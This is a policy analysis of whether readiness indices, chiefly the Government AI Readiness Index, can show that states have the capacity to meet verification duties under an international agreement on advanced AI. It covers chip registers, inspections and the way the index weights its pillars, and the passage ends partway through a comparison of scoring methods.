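# Readiness indices as a test of whether a state can meet the duties of an AI agreement

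## What readiness indices are and how an AI agreement might use them

A readiness index scores or ranks states on how prepared they are for some task. Research groups, consultancies and UN bodies publish such indices for artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and other fields. An international agreement on advanced AI would need a way to judge whether each member could carry out its duties, such as reporting large data centers or admitting inspectors, and it could use readiness indices to do so.

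Suppose a state applies to join an AI agreement. It has one large data center, run by a foreign company, and a second under construction. Its ministry of digital affairs has published a respectable AI strategy, but nobody in the government has ever counted the chips in a data center or has clear legal power to demand entry to one. The government promises, perhaps sincerely, to report both sites and let inspectors in. The existing members must decide whether it can keep that promise. They could send people to check, which takes time and money, or they could look the state up in a readiness index, find that it ranks 48th, and debate whether that is high enough.

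No such agreement exists, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts one in some detail. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would take in as many other countries as possible over time. The agreement would limit the scale of AI training and track AI chips. To find existing chips, the plan combines mandatory reporting, monitoring of power consumption, challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspect site) and several other methods. Police and intelligence agencies in the member states would do much of that work. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, acknowledge that the political will for the plan is missing today.

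### Scores, reviews and verification

Readiness indices start from indicators, which are single measured items, such as whether a state has published an AI strategy. A composite score combines many indicators into one number, usually as a weighted average. With indicators x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the score is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. A state with 80 points for its laws and 40 for its staffing gets 60 if the two count equally.

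A consortium of Chinese research institutions developed the AGILE Index 2025, a readiness index for AI governance. According to the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI*, the index covers more than 40 countries with 43 legal, institutional and societal indicators and sorts the countries into four profiles, from "all-round leaders" down to "foundation seekers".

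Two other methods look at one state at a time. In a self-assessment, a state conducts a structured review of itself, usually by answering a questionnaire. For example, a nuclear regulator's staff might go through a list of legal powers and mark which ones the regulator holds. In a peer review mission, outside experts visit at the state's request to check its arrangements and recommend changes. The same regulator might invite colleagues from abroad to read its files and interview its inspectors.

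Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. It often begins with a declaration, a state's formal report of what it holds or does, which others can compare with what they find. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has one of the stronger forms of verification, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notice, and the suspected state may not refuse it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). In a dataset of past inspection arrangements, Uppsala University (2026) found that states most commonly inspect each other. Otherwise, the treaty creates a new organization to carry out inspections, or an existing one takes on the work.

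A state needs a national authority, a body that collects the data, makes the declarations and deals with inspectors. The United States set up its On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to implement a missile treaty with the Soviet Union. According to Wasil and colleagues, under the later START treaties on strategic nuclear weapons the agency trained American inspectors, organized their visits to Russian facilities, and escorted Russian inspectors around American ones. The applicant with two data centers has no equivalent body, and a reader could not tell that from its AI strategy.

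### Four uses of a score

Members of an AI agreement could use a readiness score in at least four ways. They could bar states that score below a threshold from joining. They could use a sliding scale, with lighter duties or longer deadlines for states that score low. They could use the score to decide where money and training go. Or they could just publish a ranking and rely on embarrassment to push low-scoring states to improve. Each use requires a different kind of measure, so a score that works well for one can be useless for another.

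An entry threshold needs scores to be accurate mainly near the cutoff. If the cutoff is 60 and a score can easily be off by five points, the index can't reliably distinguish a state at 58 from one at 62, yet only the second gets in. Averaging causes a worse problem, because good laws can make up for missing practical arrangements. Suppose an index gives equal weight to a state's laws, its published strategy and its practical arrangements for receiving inspectors. An applicant that scores 90, 90 and 0 and one that scores 60 on all three both average 60 and get in, though the first has no way of receiving an inspector. A threshold would work better with a minimum for each essential item, which means dropping the composite score altogether.

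Turning states away could also undermine an agreement of this type. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt works only if it covers all countries, since development would otherwise continue wherever the rules do not apply. On that view, it is especially important to include a state with weak institutions and a large data center. A readiness threshold makes more sense as a condition for the benefits of membership than for membership itself. The same proposal would offer states access to AI infrastructure to encourage them to join, and members could reasonably withhold that access until a state could account for the chips it received.

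A sliding scale of duties avoids an abrupt change at a cutoff score, but it needs a score that means the same thing from year to year. Publishers of indices revise their indicators and weights. If duties depend on the total score, a revision can change what a state owes under a treaty even though nothing in the state has changed. Lighter reporting duties for weak states would also make those states attractive places to hide chips, so the scale would have to depend on how much computing power a state hosts as well as how well it governs.

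A rough measure is often good enough for directing help, because a mistake means giving training to people who did not need it. But donors need detailed results, since a total score of 60 does not show whether to pay for lawyers or engineers. The World Economic Forum article similarly describes the AGILE Index as valuable for the gaps it reveals, not for its ranking of countries. Honest answers matter more for this purpose than precise ones. A government has a reason to report its weaknesses if it expects assistance, but a reason to hide them if it must meet an entry threshold. One questionnaire therefore cannot easily serve both purposes unless somebody independent checks the answers.

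A public ranking has to cover many states on the same basis, so in practice its makers tend to measure things they can count without visiting each state. It also shows only how a state compares with others. A state can climb ten places because the states above it got worse, or because forty states score within a few points of one another and a small gain moves it past ten of them. But the duty to declare a data center stays the same however other states perform. Even if the members knew the ranking was accurate, they would not know whether the applicant in 48th place, or even the state in first, could do what the agreement requires.

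### Capacity, compliance and willingness

Members want to know whether a state can do what it has promised (capacity), whether it wants to (willingness), and whether it does (compliance). Readiness indices measure capacity, or things that their makers expect to go along with it, so even an ideal score for any of these uses would not show willingness or compliance.

Russia's conduct under New START, the nuclear arms treaty with the United States that took effect in 2011, shows the difference between capacity, willingness and compliance. Russia had the capacity to host American inspectors, having done so for years, but it stopped being willing to. It halted the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February, and President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. Both countries said they would stay within the treaty's limits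 on warheads and delivery systems, but Wasil and colleagues point out that this became hard to confirm without inspections. Nobody could have forecast these events from a measure of Russian institutions in 2021.

Iran's compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal fell within a few years because the bargain changed, while its capacity to comply, including the quality of its record-keeping, presumably stayed much the same. Under the deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and extensive inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran kept complying at first, as IAEA reports confirmed, then cut back as the sanctions tightened.

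Capacity can even help a state to cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection or verification process, and secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the program. Running a large secret program takes competent scientists and disciplined agencies, and both would probably raise a state's score on a readiness index.

The reverse case, a willing state that cannot deliver, gets less attention because it produces fewer scandals. In the World Economic Forum's account of the AGILE results, many middle-income countries have public awareness and political will but struggle to enforce rules and coordinate agencies. They trail high-income countries by more than 40 percentage points in capacity to implement regulation. Some countries have strong strategy documents but weak enforcement. At the extreme are paper institutions, which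 are laws, strategies or agencies that exist formally but do not do the work they were set up for.

The article also reports that countries which publish their AI governance data score markedly higher on institutional maturity, and it concludes that transparency drives progress. That may be true, but the results call for some caution, because countries that publish more documents will earn more credit on an index that relies on them, regardless of what their officials do.

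Members should therefore treat low and high scores differently. A low score is useful if it shows that an applicant has no body that could compile a declaration, because the applicant then could not comply even if it wanted to. A high score, if accurate, removes only one reason to doubt that a state will comply. However, a low score does not always mean that a state cannot comply. A state with no large data centers can meet a duty to declare them by declaring none, and for that it only needs to know its own territory well enough to be sure.

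### What binds states today

The first legally binding international treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organization separate from the European Union, but the convention is open to the EU and to states outside Europe. It has not entered into force, so it does not yet bind any party. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have signed, but China has not.

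The EU is not a member state of the Council, so its ratification counts toward the five required but not toward the three that must come from member states. Switzerland was still discussing ratification in September, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more ratifications arrived before the end of December 2026, the earliest date would be 1 April 2027.

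Once in force, the convention would require each party to report to a Conference of the Parties on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies. The first report would be due within two years of joining, with others periodically after that. The Conference would set the format of the reports and could make recommendations. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published alongside the convention, these recommendations are not legally binding, but parties should take them into account in good faith. The follow-up chapter gives no one the right to visit a party and check its report.

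Article 26 requires each party to set up or designate at least one domestic mechanism to oversee compliance, which must have independence and "the necessary powers, expertise and resources". This is an explicit capacity requirement, but the treaty includes no method for deciding whether a party meets it. Each party chooses the mechanism's form and may adapt an existing regulator or place the function inside a government body, provided that the mechanism is independent enough of the people it oversees.

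The convention also admits states without testing their capacity. A non-European state that took no part in the drafting, such as China, can join only by invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. In deciding, the parties may consider the candidate's institutions or its politics. The convention encourages parties to help outside states act consistently with it and join, but the explanatory report adds that this help need not be financial.

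In any case, its scope leaves out most of what an agreement on advanced AI would cover. It excludes national defense, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a very powerful model in a closed data center would therefore mostly be doing exempt research.

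As of December 2026, no international AI agreement in force contains verification of the kind that the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have. The EU's AI Act is binding law, and the EU has declared that it will use the Act to carry out the convention's duties regarding private companies, but the Act regulates only the EU's own market. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but such a channel lets governments talk to each other without letting them check anything.

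According to the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, checks on AI work in data centers look possible within a few years, given a serious effort that would include installing special hardware. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more guarded in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They write that the mechanisms they discuss vary in maturity, and that it will take more research and testing to find arrangements both countries would accept.

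No verified AI agreement exists, so there has been little reason to measure whether states are prepared for one. The Government AI Readiness Index measures governments' readiness to put AI to public use. The Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency) measures national commitments on cybersecurity, and the IAEA's self-assessment tools cover states' own nuclear arrangements. Members of an AI agreement who used any of these to assess an applicant would be relying on a measure built for another purpose.

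## What verification would ask of a member state

Researchers have published several designs for a verified AI agreement. The designs cover chips, cameras and satellites in detail but give much less space to the officials who would have to make the system work in each country. They borrow from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but nobody has tried the full set of methods on AI.

### What the designs would check

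*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers ten methods for detecting data centers that break agreed limits and unauthorized training runs (the computations that produce an AI model). It sorts the methods by whose consent they need. Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence can be used without the suspected state's consent. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers require that state's consent. The last two methods use chips that report their location or their activity, and need the cooperation of the countries that make the hardware.

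*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech and a high-tech way to track AI chips. In the low-tech version, each country reports which data centers house AI chips, counts the chips and keeps a register up to date. International inspectors check that a random sample of the listed chips is there, and cameras can watch for removals between visits. Scher and Thiergart rate the register and the counting as feasible within a year. In the high-tech version, the time a chip takes to answer signals from known servers would confirm its location. They estimated in 2024 that this was at least two years away, because existing chips were probably not secure enough against a determined government.

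*Summary* (2026), a plain-language version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the market for chips specialized in running finished models has grown since 2024. Such chips are probably poor at training, but a determined state might still manage to train models on them, so a register that left them out could miss hardware usable for training.

A state's duties also depend on the type of agreement. The Oxford Martin School report compares five families of agreements. Agreements to pool resources can be verified today, because members of a shared institution can usually see how it uses their contributions. Rules on what data centers may compute cannot be verified yet.

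The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, describes a lighter scheme. A company would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Firms that rent out computing power would check for that notice before giving the company access to large amounts of it. The state might then need little more than an office to receive notices and answer the firms' queries.

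Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. This helps negotiators who want an agreement soon, but it moves work onto the host state. Each sensor that isn't ready may mean another inspector who needs a visa, an escort and access to the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspection as deployable now but labor-intensive.

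### Deadlines in a draft treaty

Of these designs, only the one by Scher and colleagues is written as treaty articles, so it shows most clearly what a government would have to do and when. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Any linked or co-located group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the threshold.

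The limit is based on how long training would take. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Under the assumed settings, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. Sixteen of them would reach the monitored level in 10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁵ seconds, or about a week, and the banned level in about two years. A hundred chips would reach the banned level in about four months, and a thousand in about twelve days. A member state therefore has to look for equipment that fits in one or two server racks as well as warehouse-sized facilities.

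A member has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register with locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before any AI chips move, even within the country. Broken chips stay on the register until the coalition certifies their destruction. If another member raises a concern, the government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

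The draft's challenge inspections would be a bigger test. The state must open a suspect site within 24 hours of the request, and until then officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving the site. A state can receive up to 20 of these inspections a year.

Some of these requirements may be unrealistic. The treaty text sets a 120-day deadline for all clusters above the 16-chip limit, but Scher and colleagues' timetable, in an appendix, has the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips running into the second year. A competent government could therefore miss the deadline through no fault of its own, and a capacity test based only on the treaty text might fail nearly every state. Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

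### Eight duties and the capacity behind them

Together, the designs give a member state eight main duties. They rarely specify the staff, legal powers and records each duty requires, so the capacities and signs in the table are inferences. The choice of signs favors evidence that officials have done the job at least once, which an institution that exists only on paper could not supply.

| Duty | Capacity the state needs | One observable sign |
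|---|---|---|
| Find and register large chip holdings | A national authority with access to sales, import and electricity records, and staff who can recognize and count AI chips | The authority holds a dated list of sites, and its count matches when an outsider checks one of them |
| Compel companies to report | A law that covers private and foreign-owned operators, with penalties for silence | The authority has demanded records from a reluctant company and received them |
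| Make accurate declarations on time | One office that merges data from ministries and companies, corrects errors and answers questions within days | A trial register arrived by its deadline, with a log of later corrections |
| Admit and escort inspectors | Visa, customs and site-access procedures that work within 24 hours, trained escorts, and a legal basis for searches by foreign officials | A foreign team has gone from the airport to a server hall within the deadline |
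| Control chip exports | Licensing and customs staff who can identify AI chips and check where they end up | Officials have stopped a shipment, and can trace a sample of licensed chips to their users |
| Protect confidential data | Secure storage, access logs, and rules on what inspectors may see and take away | An outside security test took place, and the authority repaired the faults it found |
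| Receive whistleblower reports | A channel independent of the agencies and companies it covers, and legal protection against retaliation | A past report led to an inquiry, and the person who made it suffered no retaliation |
| Investigate and punish breaches | Investigators with search powers, and courts that can act against powerful firms | A closed case ended in a penalty larger than the gain from the breach |

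Some of these signs can't exist before an agreement does, since a country that has never had AI inspections has no record of hosting them. Until then, a state could point to experience in a related field, such as chemical inspections, or run a practical exercise.

The duty to compel companies may require new domestic laws, because a government can sign a treaty without gaining any new power over a private data center. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as an example. After ratifying it, the United States passed an implementing act in 1998, and the Commerce Department wrote regulations for companies to follow. An applicant that has signed the agreement but not passed such a law may have no official who can legally require a cloud company to report how many chips it owns.

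The register also covers places other than data centers. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical treaty under which data-center-quality chips may be kept only in factories, data centers, storage sites or disposal sites, or in time-limited transit between them. The authority would then have to monitor warehouses and scrap dealers, which a ministry of digital affairs has probably never dealt with.

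Protecting confidential data can conflict with proving that a declaration is accurate. One way to check a data center's declared work is to rerun part of it on a computer that both sides trust. But this requires access to the code, which Scher and Thiergart expect could be among a government's most sensitive secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a data center's location or capacity could reveal strategically valuable information. As a compromise, the draft treaty lets inspectors review training code and data under supervision but gives them no right to take away data or storage devices. Someone from the host state has to supervise them well, because overly tight rules would keep inspectors from learning anything, while loose ones would expose a company's trade secrets and make the next company resist.

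Whistleblowing and punishment raise a different problem, because under such an agreement a government enforces the rules and may also be breaking them. A domestic hotline and a good prosecutor can catch a company that hides chips from the government, but they are of little use when the government itself is hiding them. Scher and Thiergart assume that the main threat comes from well-resourced states. The draft treaty therefore lets whistleblowers report directly to the coalition and has members offer them asylum. High marks for these two duties are good evidence that a state can control its companies, but only weak evidence that it has no secret project of its own.

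### What other parties can do without the state

Satellite monitoring requires nothing from the state being observed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reveal most data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. The paper acknowledges that the figure rests on a single analysis, in which a classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary-looking air conditioning.

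The smallest clusters that satellites can reliably find are about 600 times larger than the draft treaty's limit of 16. For clusters between those sizes, outsiders still have sales records, informants and black-market intelligence, but the state itself must do much of the searching. It can interview technicians, send police to a suspicious address, and require every owner to report. Scher and colleagues also consider sting operations useful for finding small clusters at home, but not for checking on other countries, where they would raise serious questions of sovereignty.

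Outsiders also know more about who owns chips than about where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Epoch's catalog of data centers, which covers only large and visible sites, accounts for 15% of the chips. A national register would add most by recording what these public sources miss, especially the chips' locations.

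Other remote methods need a little cooperation from within the country being monitored. Aircraft need permission to enter its airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten treat power monitoring as dependent on the electricity company's cooperation, though Wasil and colleagues note that a rival could also get grid data through espionage.

Tracking new chips falls mostly on the countries that make them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory. A state that only buys chips would then mainly have to confirm that they arrived and have not been moved. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would also each run an independent verification effort built on their intelligence agencies. Other members would have few duties toward these efforts beyond not interfering with them and not hiding anything.

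An international inspectorate would bring its own specialists and instruments. The host state would have to let them in, but it would not need to know how to tell training from other uses of a chip. Remote methods cannot replace inspectors in checking rules on how chips are used because, according to the Oxford Martin School report, states have no reliable way to see in detail what another state's computers are doing. A satellite can show that a data center exists and roughly how big it is.

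Better hardware could reduce the state's share of the work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists on-site inspection as established but invasive, and location checks based on response times as novel but not invasive. If the newer method proves reliable, a government with few inspectors could still credibly show where its chips are.

### Two invented states

Northland and Southland, two invented states, want to join an agreement like the draft treaty. Northland has four big data centers, with 60,000, 25,000, 12,000 and 3,000 H100-equivalents. It also has 40 clusters in universities and companies that average 100 each, which brings the national total to 104,000. Southland has no cluster above the 16-chip limit, but it has a busy port.

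Satellites could probably find Northland's three largest sites, which hold 93% of its computing power, without help from its government. The other 7% is in 41 places that the government has to find. A small share of the chips is enough for a serious breach, since the 3,000-chip site alone could reach the banned training level in about four days.

The large sites need plenty of work even though their locations are known. Foreign inspectors may be there continuously, so Northland needs escorts on every shift, staff who can protect customers' data, and a procedure for resolving disagreements between inspectors and site managers. If chips last four years, the country replaces 26,000 a year, or about 500 a week, and must give 14 days' notice before each shipment. It needs a permanent office to maintain its register, which would otherwise go out of date almost at once.

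Southland can submit a blank register once it has checked import records, questioned universities and looked at any unusually large electricity customers. It needs a few officials who can get a challenge inspection team to a suspect site within 24 hours, but not a corps of data center escorts. It also doesn't need the rules, essential in Northland, that protect customers' workloads from foreign inspectors, because they would have nothing to apply to.

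Southland's export controls matter mainly because it has a port. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already moved between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If Southland's customs officers cannot tell a crate of AI chips from a crate of other electronics, smugglers could use the port to ship out chips that Northland has carefully registered.

Southland may also have AI developers but no data centers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can get around checks based on the location of hardware by renting computing capacity in other jurisdictions. Under the Board's notification scheme, a Southland company that planned to train a model on Northland's chips might have to notify Southland's government. The government would then need staff who could understand the notice.

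An index that scored both states on all eight duties with equal weight could rank them in the wrong order. Suppose Southland earns full marks on six duties and zero on two that do not apply to it, while Northland earns zero on admitting inspectors and full marks on the rest. Southland scores 75 and Northland 87.5, even though only Southland can meet its obligations. A fairer test would score each state only on the duties that follow from what it hosts, makes and ships.

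### Where the designs disagree or stop short

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips, because they doubt that verification can rely mainly on searching for secret data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking new chips is more tractable, but they conclude that success depends on finding the chips that are already hidden. They cannot rule out undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them. A member state would need customs officers and sales records for the first approach, and for the second it would also need investigators who can search the country for undeclared chips.

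Proposals for an AI agreement differ in the duties they include. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of chip locations, but only five include whistleblower protections and only three include export controls on AI chips. A customs service might therefore be essential under one agreement but not count towards a state's readiness for another.

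Experts disagree more sharply about how much of this work hardware could eventually take over. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for hardware checks good enough for use between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Many of the escorts and site visits would be temporary if the optimists are right, but the state's own staff and procedures would matter for as long as the agreement lasted if such checks prove impossible. It would be unwise to leave staff and procedures out of a capacity test on the assumption that the technology will arrive in time.

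Much of the government's side of the work remains unspecified. Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement and institutional design to future research, and Scher and Thiergart do not cover enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal and commercial barriers and questions of sovereignty. They also leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other's domestic enforcement works, a question similar to the one members would ask about any applicant.

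The draft treaty requires each member to create or empower a domestic agency, but the tasks it lists for that agency concern restricted research. It makes each state responsible for finding and registering chips without listing that work among the agency's tasks. It sets no minimum staff or budget. An appendix allows a state to enlist outside help with the search, but no article guarantees help to a state that cannot manage alone.

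The draft calls for something like a readiness assessment in one place. Before a member may receive chip-making equipment, the executive council must assess the risk that the member will divert it or withdraw from the agreement. Diversion depends partly on capacity, since careless customs officers can let it happen, while withdrawal is a political choice. The draft has the council assess both in a single judgment and gives no method for making it.

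## The Government AI Readiness Index

Oxford Insights, a consultancy that works with governments and public bodies, has published eight editions of the Government AI Readiness Index. In the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) rank 195 countries by how far their governments can use AI to benefit the public. The firm released it in December 2025 and replaced it in January 2026 to correct some scores and rankings. The firm's home page still listed it as the latest edition in late October 2026, but a new one may be close, since the 2023 and 2025 editions both came out in December.

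In its ranking, the index gives governments credit for benefiting the public by using AI in their own offices, paying for computing centers, helping companies adopt the technology or protecting people from its harms. Iida and colleagues want the index to give governments practical recommendations on how to respond to AI.

### From 69 indicators to one score

The index groups 69 indicators into 14 dimensions and the dimensions into six pillars, each with a score from 0 to 100. The table compares Egypt, in 52nd place, with Latvia, in 51st.

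| Pillar | What it covers | Weight | Egypt | Latvia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | A national AI policy, resources for it, international cooperation | 10% | 100.00 | 72.50 |
| AI Infrastructure | Computing capacity, supporting technology, data | 25% | 47.71 | 53.07 |
| Governance | Principles, public-sector practice, regulatory compliance | 15% | 67.50 | 82.35 |
| Public Sector Adoption | The government's own use of AI and digital services | 15% | 60.07 | 81.44 |
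| Development and Diffusion | The AI industry, skilled people, use across the economy | 25% | 47.68 | 37.18 |
| Resilience | Preparation for social, economic and security risks | 10% | 61.14 | 47.58 |
| Total | | 100% | 59.10 | 59.14 |

The report does not print the weights, but its scores are enough to work them out. Its text gives total scores for 16 countries, and the weights in the table reproduce 14 of them to within 0.01 points. The exceptions are Australia and New Zealand, whose totals seem to be left over from the December version. (The report puts Australia 9th with 73.11 points and Canada 12th with 74.66, which cannot both be right.) With the pillars in the same order as in the table, the formula is:

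Total = 0.10P + 0.25I + 0.15G + 0.15A + 0.25D + 0.10R

Only Egypt, Australia, Serbia and the United Kingdom have full marks for Policy Capacity. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* found it significant that Egypt had beaten Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have invested heavily in policy. It gave Egypt's total as 57.5 and its rank as 51st, which match the withdrawn December version. Based on the corrected pillar scores, the total is about 59.1.

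A perfect score on a pillar that counts for 10% adds 10 points to the total. If Egypt had scored zero on Policy Capacity, its total would have fallen to 49.1 and its rank to 72nd. Switzerland ranks 26th with only 39 points on that pillar because it does well on the others. A state can make up for a loss on one pillar with a gain on another, at a rate set by the ratio of their weights, so one extra point for AI Infrastructure offsets a loss of 2.5 points for Policy Capacity.

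Egypt's and Latvia's total scores differ by only 0.04 points, but Egypt leads by 27.5 points on Policy Capacity and Latvia leads by more than 21 on Public Sector Adoption. Someone choosing between them for a particular job would learn almost nothing from the totals. Their order also depends on the pillars' weights. If all six pillars counted equally, Egypt would score 64.0 and Latvia 62.4.

The same thing happens inside each pillar. Policy Capacity combines a country's plans, its spending on them and its cooperation with other countries, so a detailed strategy can make up for having few partners abroad. The scoring also looks coarse. Eleven countries, including Fiji, Tanzania and Venezuela, score exactly 15.50 for Policy Capacity, which suggests that the pillar contains a few items with fixed marks.

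A ranking this wide has to rely heavily on existing data. Scoring 195 countries on 69 indicators takes 13,455 values, and the report lists 15 researchers, who would each have to find about 900 values if they collected everything themselves. Using existing data is sensible for a global ranking, but it excludes much of what an AI agreement would need, since nobody collects worldwide data on how quickly officials can get a foreign team into a server hall.

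Some of the data may come from the governments being rated. The 2024 edition drew on the World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index, a survey of digital government. The latest round of that survey combines self-reported answers from 158 economies with public data on 39 that did not take part (Vasconcelos, Dener and colleagues, 2025, *2025 GTMI Brief*). If the AI readiness index still uses the survey, a government that overstated its digital services there could improve its readiness score without dealing with Oxford Insights.

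### What the index records about compute, law, cooperation and security

Four subjects in the index overlap with the duties of an AI agreement. The report describes each pillar with examples from many countries but does not list the 69 indicators, so the third column of this table is inferred from those descriptions.

| Subject | Pillar | What it mainly records | What members would still need to know |
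|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | AI Infrastructure | A result: computing capacity exists | Whether officials know where the chips are and can trace exports |
| Regulation | Governance | Documents, with some activity | Whether officials have made a reluctant company report, or punished one |
| International cooperation | Policy Capacity | Activity: joining and signing | Whether declarations are accurate and inspectors can get in |
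| Security risks | Resilience | Documents and membership of networks | Whether confidential data is safe and whistleblowers have protection |

The compute pillar is the closest in subject to the treaty's duties and perhaps the most misleading. A country scores higher on it for having computing capacity that its government and companies can rely on. India's government, for example, set out to buy 10,000 GPUs (the type of processor that does most AI work) and has acquired 38,000, which Iida and colleagues report as a success. Under the draft treaty discussed earlier, the government would have to declare and track such chips, so acquiring more would raise its readiness score but also add to the national authority's work. The pillar carries a quarter of the total weight, so a state could rise in the ranking while becoming less able to meet its duties.

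In scoring regulation, Iida and colleagues deliberately give credit for soft law, such as voluntary guidance, as well as binding law, because they reason that different political systems can reach similar goals in different ways. Japan, which they describe as preferring guidance to enforced rules, gets 80.46 points for Governance. Canada gets 76.85, although its main AI bill died when the session of Parliament ended in January 2025. Those scores may be fair for what the index measures, but guidance does not give an official the power to demand a chip count from a cloud company.

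Binding laws can be weak too. The United States scores 82.50 for Governance, and the report highlights California's SB 53, a 2025 law that protects whistleblowers and requires developers of the most advanced models to monitor risks. The maximum fine under the law is $1 million. The same chapter describes Stargate, a joint venture that has pledged up to $500 billion for AI infrastructure. For companies on that scale, a $1 million fine is probably too small to outweigh the gain from a breach.

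In the index, cooperation mostly means joining agreements and groups. The report mentions bilateral technology deals, regional working groups and Uruguay's signature of the Council of Europe's AI convention. A state that takes part in none of these might be a difficult treaty partner. However, Iran, despite its troubled history with the 2015 nuclear deal, scores 84.50 for Policy Capacity, the pillar that includes cooperation. That is the same as Germany and seven points more than France. The pillar also covers other things, so the score is not necessarily wrong, but it is clearly no guide to how a government will treat inspectors.

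Resilience includes preparation for new threats to national security. The report's evidence of this preparation is often a commitment or a membership. In sub-Saharan Africa, 13 countries have strategies that commit to monitoring AI risks, but only four set out a detailed method for assessing them. Kenya is the region's only member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study AI risks. It ranks 18th in the world for Resilience with 70.74 points, ahead of Canada and the Netherlands. Iida and colleagues also link the Pacific's place on this pillar to Australia's and New Zealand's membership in the network. Membership gives a state contacts who could help in a crisis, but it is little evidence that the state's own specialists could investigate an undeclared training run.

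Türkiye is the clearest case of a government receiving credit for plans it has not carried out. Iida and colleagues write that commitments in its national strategy from several years ago remain unfulfilled. Its Policy Capacity score is 77.00, half a point below that of France, which ranks second overall. The pillar is supposed to reflect a government's ability to implement policy as well as design it, so unfulfilled commitments should presumably lower the score more than this.

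The Public Sector Adoption pillar comes closer to measuring performance, since it covers how well a government delivers services online. Estonia scores 99.63 on it. A government that runs reliable digital services might find it easier to build a chip register and keep it up to date, so this pillar could be more informative than the ones whose names sound more relevant to verification. But people usually want the services a government offers them, whereas a company hiding chips does not want to be in the register.

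None of the pillar descriptions directly covers the eight duties in the previous section. The largest omissions are export controls and site access for foreign inspectors, because not even a related indicator seems to address them. A state could get perfect scores on all six pillars and still have no official authorized to let inspectors into a site.

### Why China rose 15 places

China rose from 23rd place in the 2024 edition to 8th in the 2025 edition. Oxford Insights changed both the question and the method between the two editions, so the change in rank cannot show that China became more capable, though it may well have.

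The 2024 edition measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. It had 40 indicators in three pillars (Government, Technology Sector, and Data and Infrastructure). According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, the firm averaged the indicators into dimensions, the dimensions into pillars and the pillars into a total, with equal weights throughout. The edition covered 195 countries, up from the 188 reported by the Tashkent Times.

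Write x₂₄ and x₂₅ for a country's data in the two years, and f₂₄ and f₂₅ for the two scoring methods. The change in its score is then:

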